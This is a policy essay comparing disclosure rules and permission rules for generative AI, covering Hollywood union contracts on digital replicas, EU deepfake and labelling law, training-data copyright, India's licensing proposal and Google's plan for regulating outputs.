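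The producer owns its scan of an actor, but SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Background Basics* (2024) explains that the producer can't use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. Some producers have added a sentence to the daily paperwork that grants them the actor's "simulated likeness and voice". The union holds that the contract overrides such language, because a producer has to bargain over replicas with the union and can't avoid this by having one actor sign a form.

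### Speaking roles, the dead and the exceptions

Actors with speaking roles have similar rights and earn more. If a replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer generally pays her for the days it estimates she would have worked, but there are exceptions, for example when her existing fee would already have covered those days. For a television series, SAG-AFTRA tells members that the producer must identify each episode and describe how it will use the replica there.

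An actor's consent continues after her death unless she limited it. If she never consented, the producer must ask whoever represents her estate, or the union if the producer can't find a representative. The first rule favours producers slightly, because an actor who signs a broad consent at 30 may not think about what it allows after she dies.

A producer doesn't need consent for changes that leave a scene substantially as the actor performed it, or for ordinary editing such as removing noise and adjusting make-up. The 2023 terms also exempted dubbing. To use a replica of an actor it never hired, a producer must get consent unless free-speech law protects the use, as it may for parody or a biographical film.

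If a producer breaks these rules, the claim goes to an arbitrator, who can award only money, so nobody can use the contract to have the scene removed from the film. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a property rule protects the actor until the producer ignores it, and after that her protection is closer to a liability rule.

### What changed in 2026

The writers gained little on AI in their 2026 contract. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, it keeps every protection from 2023 and also requires studios to tell the guild about certain training licences. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* describes licensing writers' work for AI training as now "slightly more onerous" for studios, which seems about right.

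The actors gained more. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists these changes, among others:

- The rules now cover replicas made without a scan. The 2023 definition required the actor's "physical participation", but a producer can now build a replica from footage it already has.
- From July 2027, new productions will need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.
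- A producer can't justify a change as "scripted" by pointing to a script that the actor hadn't received by the time she performed the scene.
- During a strike, producers may not use a replica where they would need the actor's consent and she could refuse to work. Otherwise, a studio could keep filming with copies of the strikers.
- A producer must have an "articulable business reason" for wanting a scan, but doesn't have to tell the actor the reason automatically.

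The last change helps actors less than it seems to, because they can hardly judge a reason they don't know. The union will probably have to ask for it.

The hardest negotiations concerned *synthetic performers*, AI-made characters that look like real actors but don't resemble any particular person. The best known is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" that caused an outcry in 2025. A consent requirement doesn't work for them because there is no identifiable person to ask. The 2023 contract only required producers to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any", when they used a synthetic performer in place of a human.

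The union was expected to demand a so-called "Tilly Tax", under which a producer using a synthetic performer would pay into a fund whatever a human would have earned. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider it. Instead, they agreed that they don't intend to use a synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". A producer must show that it adds this value compared with both a real actor and a digital replica of that actor. The comparison with a replica matters because a replica can do nearly everything a synthetic can, including stunts that would kill a person, and the actor gets paid for its use. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to.

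The 2026 contract also lets the union seek damages above the wage that a human would have earned. Suppose a role would have paid $20,000 and the union wins half of the cases in which a producer breaks the rule. If damages were capped at the wage, a producer who broke the rule would expect to pay $10,000, half the cost of hiring someone. Awards would have to reach $40,000 for breaking the rule to cost as much, on average, as hiring someone. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that notice, bargaining and arbitration should take about a month. That wait would be costly for a production with a booked studio.

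More than 90% of the actors who voted approved the deal, though only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). The directors' union also won a requirement that studios be more open with directors about their use of generative AI, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a comparison by the employment law firm Jackson Lewis.

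### Training on existing films and scripts

Neither union has won a right to refuse AI training. In 2023 the writers only reserved the right to argue that training on their scripts violates rights they have kept. The actors got regular meetings to discuss payment, "if any", for the use of their recorded work to train synthetic performers.

Both unions now receive written notice if a company sells a training licence. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) requires notice only when a company grants the licence for payment to an unaffiliated outsider, to train a commercially available public system to create new outputs. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including any payment for writers. The company doesn't have to give notice if it trains its own model on its archive or gives scripts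 to a sister company. The notice goes to the guild and the discussion may be confidential, so writers whose scripts are licensed might not learn the terms.

This provides for disclosure about inputs but doesn't require permission to use them, like the training-data summaries that California requires. It is more useful than those summaries because the guild learns of a particular deal and can negotiate, but the company can still refuse to pay writers anything.

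Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, much as academic publishers own their authors' articles. Writers therefore depend on the studios to defend the scripts against AI developers, but worry that the studios will sell the scripts. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, urging them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work.

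### Why it helps to bargain together

A background actor who refused a scan on her own would be as easy to replace as an Illinois job applicant who refuses AI analysis. In 2023 the whole union refused at once. The actors' strike lasted 118 days and the writers' 148, and producers couldn't finish most scripted American productions by hiring more compliant actors. The terms the unions won apply to every covered job, so an actor who needs the work can't undercut the others by accepting less.

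Britain's actors are trying to get similar leverage. In December 2025 members of their union, Equity, voted overwhelmingly to refuse digital scanning, according to Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026). The ballot was indicative, meaning it tested members' willingness to act but didn't authorise action.

Unions can also find breaches that one person would miss. The Writers Guild asks members to report any AI-made material they receive. It can compare those reports across studios, and labour law lets it demand information it needs to enforce the contract. If it asks, companies must also meet with the guild at least twice a year to discuss their use of AI. If the guild finds a breach, it can take the case to arbitration, so a writer doesn't have to sue a company she hopes will hire her again.

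The small number of employers makes this manageable. The guild says that five companies dominate American film: Disney, NBCUniversal, Sony, Paramount and Warner Brothers. Monitoring them is much easier than monitoring every website that might copy a photograph. But having few employers also weakens the people who work for them, because they have fewer alternatives if they refuse a studio's terms. In July 2026 the guild sued over Paramount's planned $111 billion merger with Warner Brothers, arguing that it would reduce writers' pay and jobs (Techdirt's *Writers guild* reproduces part of the complaint).

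### Few public tests so far

No grievance or arbitration award under either contract's AI terms seems to have become public in the three years since the strikes. This could mean that the studios obey the rules, that they rarely use AI in ways the rules cover, that breaches go unnoticed, or that the unions settle disputes privately. New York's missing hiring audits are hard to interpret for the same reason, though the unions have access that job applicants lack.

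The closest public dispute involved a video game, which falls under a different contract. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board after the game *Fortnite* used AI to give Darth Vader the voice of the late James Earl Jones. Jones's family had agreed to this, but the union objected that the company hadn't bargained with it over replacing the living actors who imitate that voice. Consent from the person copied doesn't protect the actors whom the copy replaces, so the union also wanted notice and bargaining.

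### Who is left out, and the studios' case

The contracts bind only companies that have signed them. An actor in a non-union film, an advertisement by a small firm or a foreign production outside the agreement has to rely on general likeness laws, such as the one Denmark has proposed. Even for union members, the film terms don't automatically cover other work. Television animation, for example, has separate contracts, which members ratified in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

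Consent can also become a condition of employment. A background actor may refuse a scan, but nothing in the 2023 terms stops the producer from hiring someone who agrees. Since 2026, producers have needed a business reason for a scan. This gives the union grounds for a challenge if producers begin scanning everyone by default, but it doesn't guarantee the job to an actor who refuses.

The studios' main argument is that unions want rules for practices that barely exist. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the "Tilly Tax" was unacceptable partly because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for their companies. The studios have long resisted contract terms for technology that has no established use, and that resistance helped cause the 2023 strikes. They can also point out that film-makers have altered performances digitally for decades. If actors could veto every such change, one person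 could hold up the release of a film that hundreds had worked on.

These are good reasons for the editing exceptions and for settling some questions case by case. They are weaker reasons not to set a price for synthetic performers in advance. If the studios really have no plans to use synthetic performers, a tax on their use would cost the studios nothing. The union will also have much less leverage once the technology is cheap and productions depend on it.

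## Who carries the burden, and how the two strategies interact

In Hollywood, the unions check whether studios keep their promises about AI and can take them to arbitration. Most people affected by AI have nobody to do this for them. The table below shows who carries each burden under nine rules. It lists the writers' and actors' contracts separately because the writers' contract relies mostly on disclosure and the actors' mostly on consent.

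| Rule | Who acts first | Who notices a breach | Who proves it | Penalty | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU labels on AI content | The generator's provider and professional users | Viewers, or anyone with a detector | The authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Labelled fakes still influence viewers, and private users needn't label theirs |
| New York hiring audits | The employer | So far, mostly researchers | The city | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Employers can keep using a biased tool |
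| EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | The tool's provider | Anyone who tests the tool | The authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Overseas sites stay online |
| California training-data summaries | The developer | Anyone if the summary is missing, almost nobody if it is false | Probably the Attorney General | Up to $2,500 per violation | Authors can't learn whether a developer used their books |
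| US copyright in books | The developer, unless the use is fair | The owner | The owner proves copying, the developer proves fair use | Usually $750 to $150,000 per registered work | Owners get nothing where training is fair use |
| EU opt-out from data mining | The owner | The owner | The owner | Damages for copyright infringement | Copies on other people's sites and in trained models |
| Face-scan laws in Illinois and the EU | The company | The person scanned, if she hears of it | She does in Illinois, usually a regulator in the EU | $1,000 to $5,000 per violation in Illinois, large fines in the EU | Police in most places can still search for her face |
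| Hollywood writers' contract | The studio, by disclosing AI drafts | The writer or the guild | The guild, at arbitration | An arbitrator's award | Studios can license scripts for AI training |
| Hollywood actors' contract | The producer, by getting consent | The actor or the union | The union, at arbitration | Money only | An actor who refuses a scan can lose the job |

### Where the burden really falls

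In eight of the nine rows, the company has to act first, and only under the EU's opt-out does the affected person have to. But a company can easily skip its duty if nobody checks.

A penalty deters a company only in proportion to the chance that somebody notices the breach, proves it and collects the money. If Clearview had a 1% chance of having to pay its €95.7 million in EU fines, their expected cost would be less than €1 million.

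US copyright law and the Illinois face-scan law have brought in the most money. Both set a fixed sum per work or per violation, and in both cases the defendant had assets that the court could reach. Public agencies have done worse, and New York's agency missed most of the breaches that state auditors found.

Whether outsiders can see a breach seems to matter more than whether the rule requires disclosure or permission. Outsiders can rarely spot a hidden audit or a novel in a model's training data, but anyone can test an undressing app. Visibility isn't enough, though, since most of the popular undressing sites stayed online when the ban on those apps took effect. Hollywood doesn't fit the pattern well either, because many breaches there would be hard to see from outside, but the unions have members inside the productions.

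The last column divides more neatly between the two strategies. Even if everybody obeys a disclosure rule, the biased tool or the unlicensed copying can continue. Full compliance with a permission rule stops the unwanted use, but usually leaves some people unprotected, such as those whose pictures a developer copied years ago. The writers' contract is an exception among the disclosure rules because it ties a higher fee to what the studio discloses.

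### What each strategy can reach

Output transparency gives knowledge to an audience, and input permission gives control, and sometimes payment, to a source. This suggests a simple division of labour in which disclosure deals with deception and permission deals with unwanted use or exposure.

The label experiments only partly support the first half of this claim. Most people learned from the labels where the content came from, but the content kept much of its influence, and in one experiment the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Disclosure therefore addresses deception about facts much less reliably than deception about origin.

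The ratio published in a hiring audit helps a rejected applicant only if somebody acts on it, and there is little evidence that anybody has. But at least one employer stopped using its hiring tools for jobs in New York, apparently to avoid the law's duties. A disclosure requirement can therefore reduce harms other than deception if a company would rather stop than disclose. Disclosure did not prevent the sexual deepfakes on X, which Grok posted openly under its own name.

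### Permission needs transparency

People can't refuse or charge for a use of their work that they don't know about. The photographer Robert Kneschke could sue LAION because LAION had published its list of images. Commercial developers rarely publish such lists.

The *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), from India's industry department (DPIIT), found that an opt-out is largely ineffective unless developers fully disclose what they trained on, because small creators otherwise can't check whether a crawler ignored their refusal. But the committee thought full disclosure might be too burdensome for developers, and this was one of its reasons for rejecting an opt-out system. It recommended that owners be paid but have no right to refuse.

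Membership access, which is limited to questions about particular works, would be a much smaller demand than the full disclosure the committee rejected.

### Permission can punish candour

Strong rights over inputs make it risky for a developer to disclose what it trained on. The authors who sued Anthropic got their first lead from the company's acknowledgement that it had used the Pile. A developer that had not disclosed its training data would have been harder to sue.

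The fear of lawsuits can also improve conduct. Shen and colleagues suggest that a duty to disclose how data was collected may discourage developers from taking data in ways that other companies' terms forbid. Whether developers change how they collect data or stay silent about it depends on the penalty for silence. If that penalty is as large as the cost of a lawsuit, developers may as well use data they are allowed to take.

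Lawmakers could also encourage disclosure, for example by limiting damages to the ordinary minimum of $750 per work for developers that published an accurate list before anybody sued. For the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement, the total would have been $362 million, about a quarter of what the company agreed to pay. Authors would get less per book, but more of them would learn that they had a claim. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many uses now go undiscovered, which nobody outside the companies knows.

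### Disclosure can stand in for protection

A disclosure rule lets lawmakers say they have dealt with a problem. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who uses "transparency-washing" for disclosure that gives an illusion of substantive change and so benefits large technology companies.

The EU's treatment of sexual deepfakes looks like an example. The AI Act originally dealt with them only through its labelling duty, and lawmakers added the ban after Grok had begun generating images of people undressed on X. The labelling duty may not have delayed the ban, since lawmakers may not have foreseen a mainstream chatbot doing this at scale, and they acted fairly quickly once it did. Still, the existing rule made it easy to classify deepfakes as a transparency problem.

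Enforcing disclosure rules may also draw resources away from pursuing worse practices, as Shen and colleagues warn. In the EU, national authorities will often have to divide their inspectors between looking for missing labels and illegal undressing apps.

### Marks on outputs can reveal misused inputs

The EU requires hidden marks mainly so that people can detect AI content, but the marks can also reveal what a developer trained on. If a rival trains a model on a large amount of a chatbot's watermarked text, the new model can learn the chatbot's preference for green words, and the chatbot's maker can detect that preference in the rival's output. Shen and colleagues list watermarking as a way for developers to check whether competitors trained on their models' outputs.

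It is less clear what the company could do with this evidence. OpenAI's terms forbid people to use its models' output to develop competing models, but they also give users ownership of that output. Shen and colleagues cite legal scholars who point out that such restrictions may be hard to enforce, since copyright may not apply to the output.

For now, this use of marks helps AI companies more than authors. A novelist can't add a statistical watermark to a book already in print. The woman in the photograph gains a little, because a surviving mark could help a regulator find out whose safeguards failed.

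### Can consent to AI be informed?

In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), who both work at Hugging Face, object to relying on permission. They argue that consent normally depends on a limited purpose, a foreseeable outcome and a way to withdraw, and that generative AI undermines all three.

Their *scope problem* is that nobody can foresee what a model will produce. A voice actor may agree to record samples for audiobooks, and the resulting model can then make that voice endorse a politician. Their *temporality problem* is that consent is easy to give but almost impossible to withdraw once the data has shaped the model's weights. Their *autonomy trap* is that a free choice today can limit choices later. Someone who shares a financial history may help build the system that later denies them credit.

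The scope problem is serious for consent to training but much weaker for consent to particular outputs. The actors' contract requires a reasonably specific description of each new use of a digital copy, and the EU's rule on sexual images requires consent to the particular picture. The voice actor could agree only to audiobooks. The provider would have to enforce that limit, but she would at least know what she had agreed to.

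Technical fixes for withdrawal are limited. Pistilli and Trevelin describe one called SISA, which splits the training data into parts so that removing an item means retraining only the part of the system that used it. With 20 equal parts, a single request would require about a twentieth of the work. But 100 requests spread at random would have about a 90% chance of touching every part, so the developer would usually have to retrain everything. The French data protection authority has recommended periodic retraining where this isn't disproportionate. Retraining a large model often would be, so consent to training should probably count as permanent, and companies should say so when they ask for it.

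All these objections concern the value of consent and do little to weaken a refusal. If the woman can't understand what she is agreeing to, her agreement may not justify the use, but her refusal still protects her. The argument therefore supports stricter limits on using people's data, not freedom to use it without asking. Pistilli and Trevelin want to move the burden to developers, with defaults that protect privacy and less need to ask people for consent. They also discuss the view that consent waives a norm that otherwise stands, which fits opt-in much better than opt-out.

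### Refusing without bargaining power

A right to refuse also does little for someone who would lose too much by using it, like the Illinois applicant who loses her chance of a job if she refuses AI analysis. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of Facebook, whose users had to let it collect their data from other websites and apps to have an account. In 2019 Germany's competition authority ruled that this was an abuse of Facebook's dominant position. Users could refuse only by leaving the country's dominant social network.

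Gondwe (2026) makes a similar point about opt-outs in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. An opt-out lets the developer collect by default and gives everyone the same formal choice. But a large media company has lawyers and engineers, while a freelance journalist or a small African publisher may never learn that a developer used their work.

The best reply is that unequal power is a reason to strengthen the right to refuse, and there are known ways to do so. The law can forbid companies to punish a refusal, for instance by guaranteeing job applicants a human assessment. Competition authorities can intervene, as in Germany. People can also refuse together, as the actors did, but self-employed authors and photographers often can't strike effectively, and competition law may limit their collective bargaining.

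### Do licence fees protect the richest developers?

Developers argue that paying for inputs would leave the field to the few companies that can afford it. Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court accepted a version of this argument in July 2026, when he refused the news agency ANI's request to stop OpenAI from using its articles until the case was decided. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that he thought that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources, and that an order against OpenAI would particularly hurt models being developed in India.

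The worry is reasonable when each owner sets its own price. A start-up couldn't pay HarperCollins' rate for every book in the Anthropic settlement. Negotiating with thousands of owners also takes staff that a small company doesn't have.

A fee based on revenue removes most of that disadvantage. At a 2% rate, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay $200 million and a start-up with $1 million would pay $20,000. Free inputs alone wouldn't open the market. The law professor Daryl Lim told PYMNTS that the few firms able to train the largest models also control computing power, cloud services and distribution. A newcomer with free inputs would still have to rent computers, possibly from a competitor.

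### Payment without refusal in India

For its compulsory licence, India's committee proposed that developers pay a percentage of their revenue from systems trained on copyrighted content. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. One non-profit body would collect the money, with a member organisation for each class of work, such as music or books. Those organisations would pay their own members and anyone else who had registered a work.

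Neither side had asked for this. Most of the technology companies consulted wanted a blanket exception that would let them train for free, and every content-industry representative wanted voluntary licences. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, formally dissented because it preferred a data-mining exception, with a machine-readable opt-out for public pages and contract terms to protect other content.

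The plan's main advantage is that it needs much less transparency than other permission rules. The collecting body would have to know a company's revenue, which accountants can audit, but wouldn't have to show that the company used any particular book. Authors wouldn't have to notice or prove that their work was used.

That advantage becomes a weakness when the body shares out the money. Without a record of which works each developer used, it would have to divide the money by some rough substitute. If royalties came to a billion rupees a year and owners registered ten million works, an equal split would pay 100 rupees per work, or about a dollar. Paying by sales would favour bestsellers, whether or not they contributed more to the models.

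Owners also lose their veto. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a critique of the plan, points out that in February 2024 the commerce ministry still held that developers needed permission for commercial uses beyond the existing exceptions. Losing the veto matters less for works on public sale, because most of their owners mainly want to be paid. It matters far more for a face, because paying someone for an unwanted picture of them doesn't undo it. A statutory licence is therefore plausible for books and news but a bad way to handle likenesses.

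The proposal has stalled. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that the committee had yet to prepare its second paper. The government had promised that paper, which is meant to cover authorship and liability for AI output, by February. The Delhi ruling may weaken the plan further. The judge provisionally found that OpenAI's training on ANI's articles was fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. If higher courts agree, developers would owe nothing under current law and would have little reason to support a scheme that charges them.

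### Google's case for regulating outputs

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposes leaving inputs mostly alone. It recommends that governance of ordinary AI products "address outputs, not inputs" and use existing law against specific harms. Copyright infringement would depend on whether a particular text or image copies an existing work, however the developer built the model. Copyright owners would report infringing outputs, and companies would take them down.

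Google has an interest in free training data, but the argument has merit. Courts and regulators can see outputs, such as the song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers or the pictures from an undressing app. If a model never reproduces a novel or anything close to it, the harm to the novelist is also harder to identify.

Clearview is a difficult case for this approach. Its system outputs a list of matches on a police officer's screen, which the people in the pictures never see. A rule about outputs could limit which searches the police may run, but only the police and the company would know whether the police followed it. The rule would also leave the collection of billions of faces in place, along with the risk that a later owner or another government would use it differently.

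Gondwe objects that many AI harms build up gradually, while the law is good at dealing with a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution. A chatbot that summarises a local newspaper's reporting may cause the paper to lose readers and advertising without clearly copying any one article. Market dilution by AI-written novels is the same kind of harm. Output rules could reach such harms only if lawmakers extended them beyond copying, which Google doesn't propose.

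Google makes an exception to its principle for the most advanced models. It proposes an industry-funded regulator, under federal supervision, that would set standards for building and testing them before release.

### Candour about outputs and liability for them

The phrase "regulating outputs" covers two demands. *Candour* requires someone to say that AI made the content or the decision. *Liability* requires someone to stop a harmful output or pay for it. A deepfake that humiliates a woman still harms her if it is labelled, whereas an AI-written birthday card without a label is harmless even though it fails the candour requirement.

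In its plan, Google calls for both strategies. It wants Congress to require hidden watermarks and signed metadata, and it supports a national standard against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. It is sceptical of visible labels, warning that too many cause fatigue and that people may take unlabelled content as real, an effect some of the label experiments found.

Liability for outputs also creates a burden, because under notice-and-takedown rules, such as the US removal law for intimate images, the injured person has to find and report each copy.

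Colorado combines the two demands. According to PYMNTS, the state revised its AI law in May 2026 to require businesses to identify where AI materially influences important decisions about people and to notify consumers when that influence leads to a bad outcome. This is better aimed than New York's rule because rejected people receive the notice directly instead of having to search for it on a web page. But businesses still judge whether AI "materially" influenced a decision, much as New York employers decide whether a tool "substantially" assists theirs, so the same loophole may reappear.

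### Which rules regulators can enforce

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible ways to regulate AI. Licensing here means government permission to operate, not copyright permission. According to Shen and colleagues, the paper argues that disclosure may be feasible and cheap to adopt but may not give consumers protection they can act on.

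The cases support this and also suggest when the other tools are practical. Auditing needs a standard to check against and an auditor with access. New York gives auditors a formula but sets no passing score, and employers pay the auditors. For the most advanced models, standards barely exist, so Google suggests that auditors start by checking whether each company follows its own published procedures. The reports would go to the regulator confidentially, so the public would learn little from them.

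Government licensing needs a clear line between the systems it covers and the rest. Google would start with models trained using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, though it concedes that this threshold would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Licensing could work for the handful of companies that train models this large, but not for the thousands of small apps that alter photographs, because an authority would have to review every one before release.

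Shen and colleagues recommend that a disclosure law name one responsible agency, give it enough resources and set penalties in proportion to the violation. California's training-data law does none of this. Its rules for data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, come closer. Brokers must register with the state and pay an annual fee, and the state's privacy agency has taken action against some that didn't. The fee funds a public registry where people can request deletion of their data without first finding out which companies might hold it.
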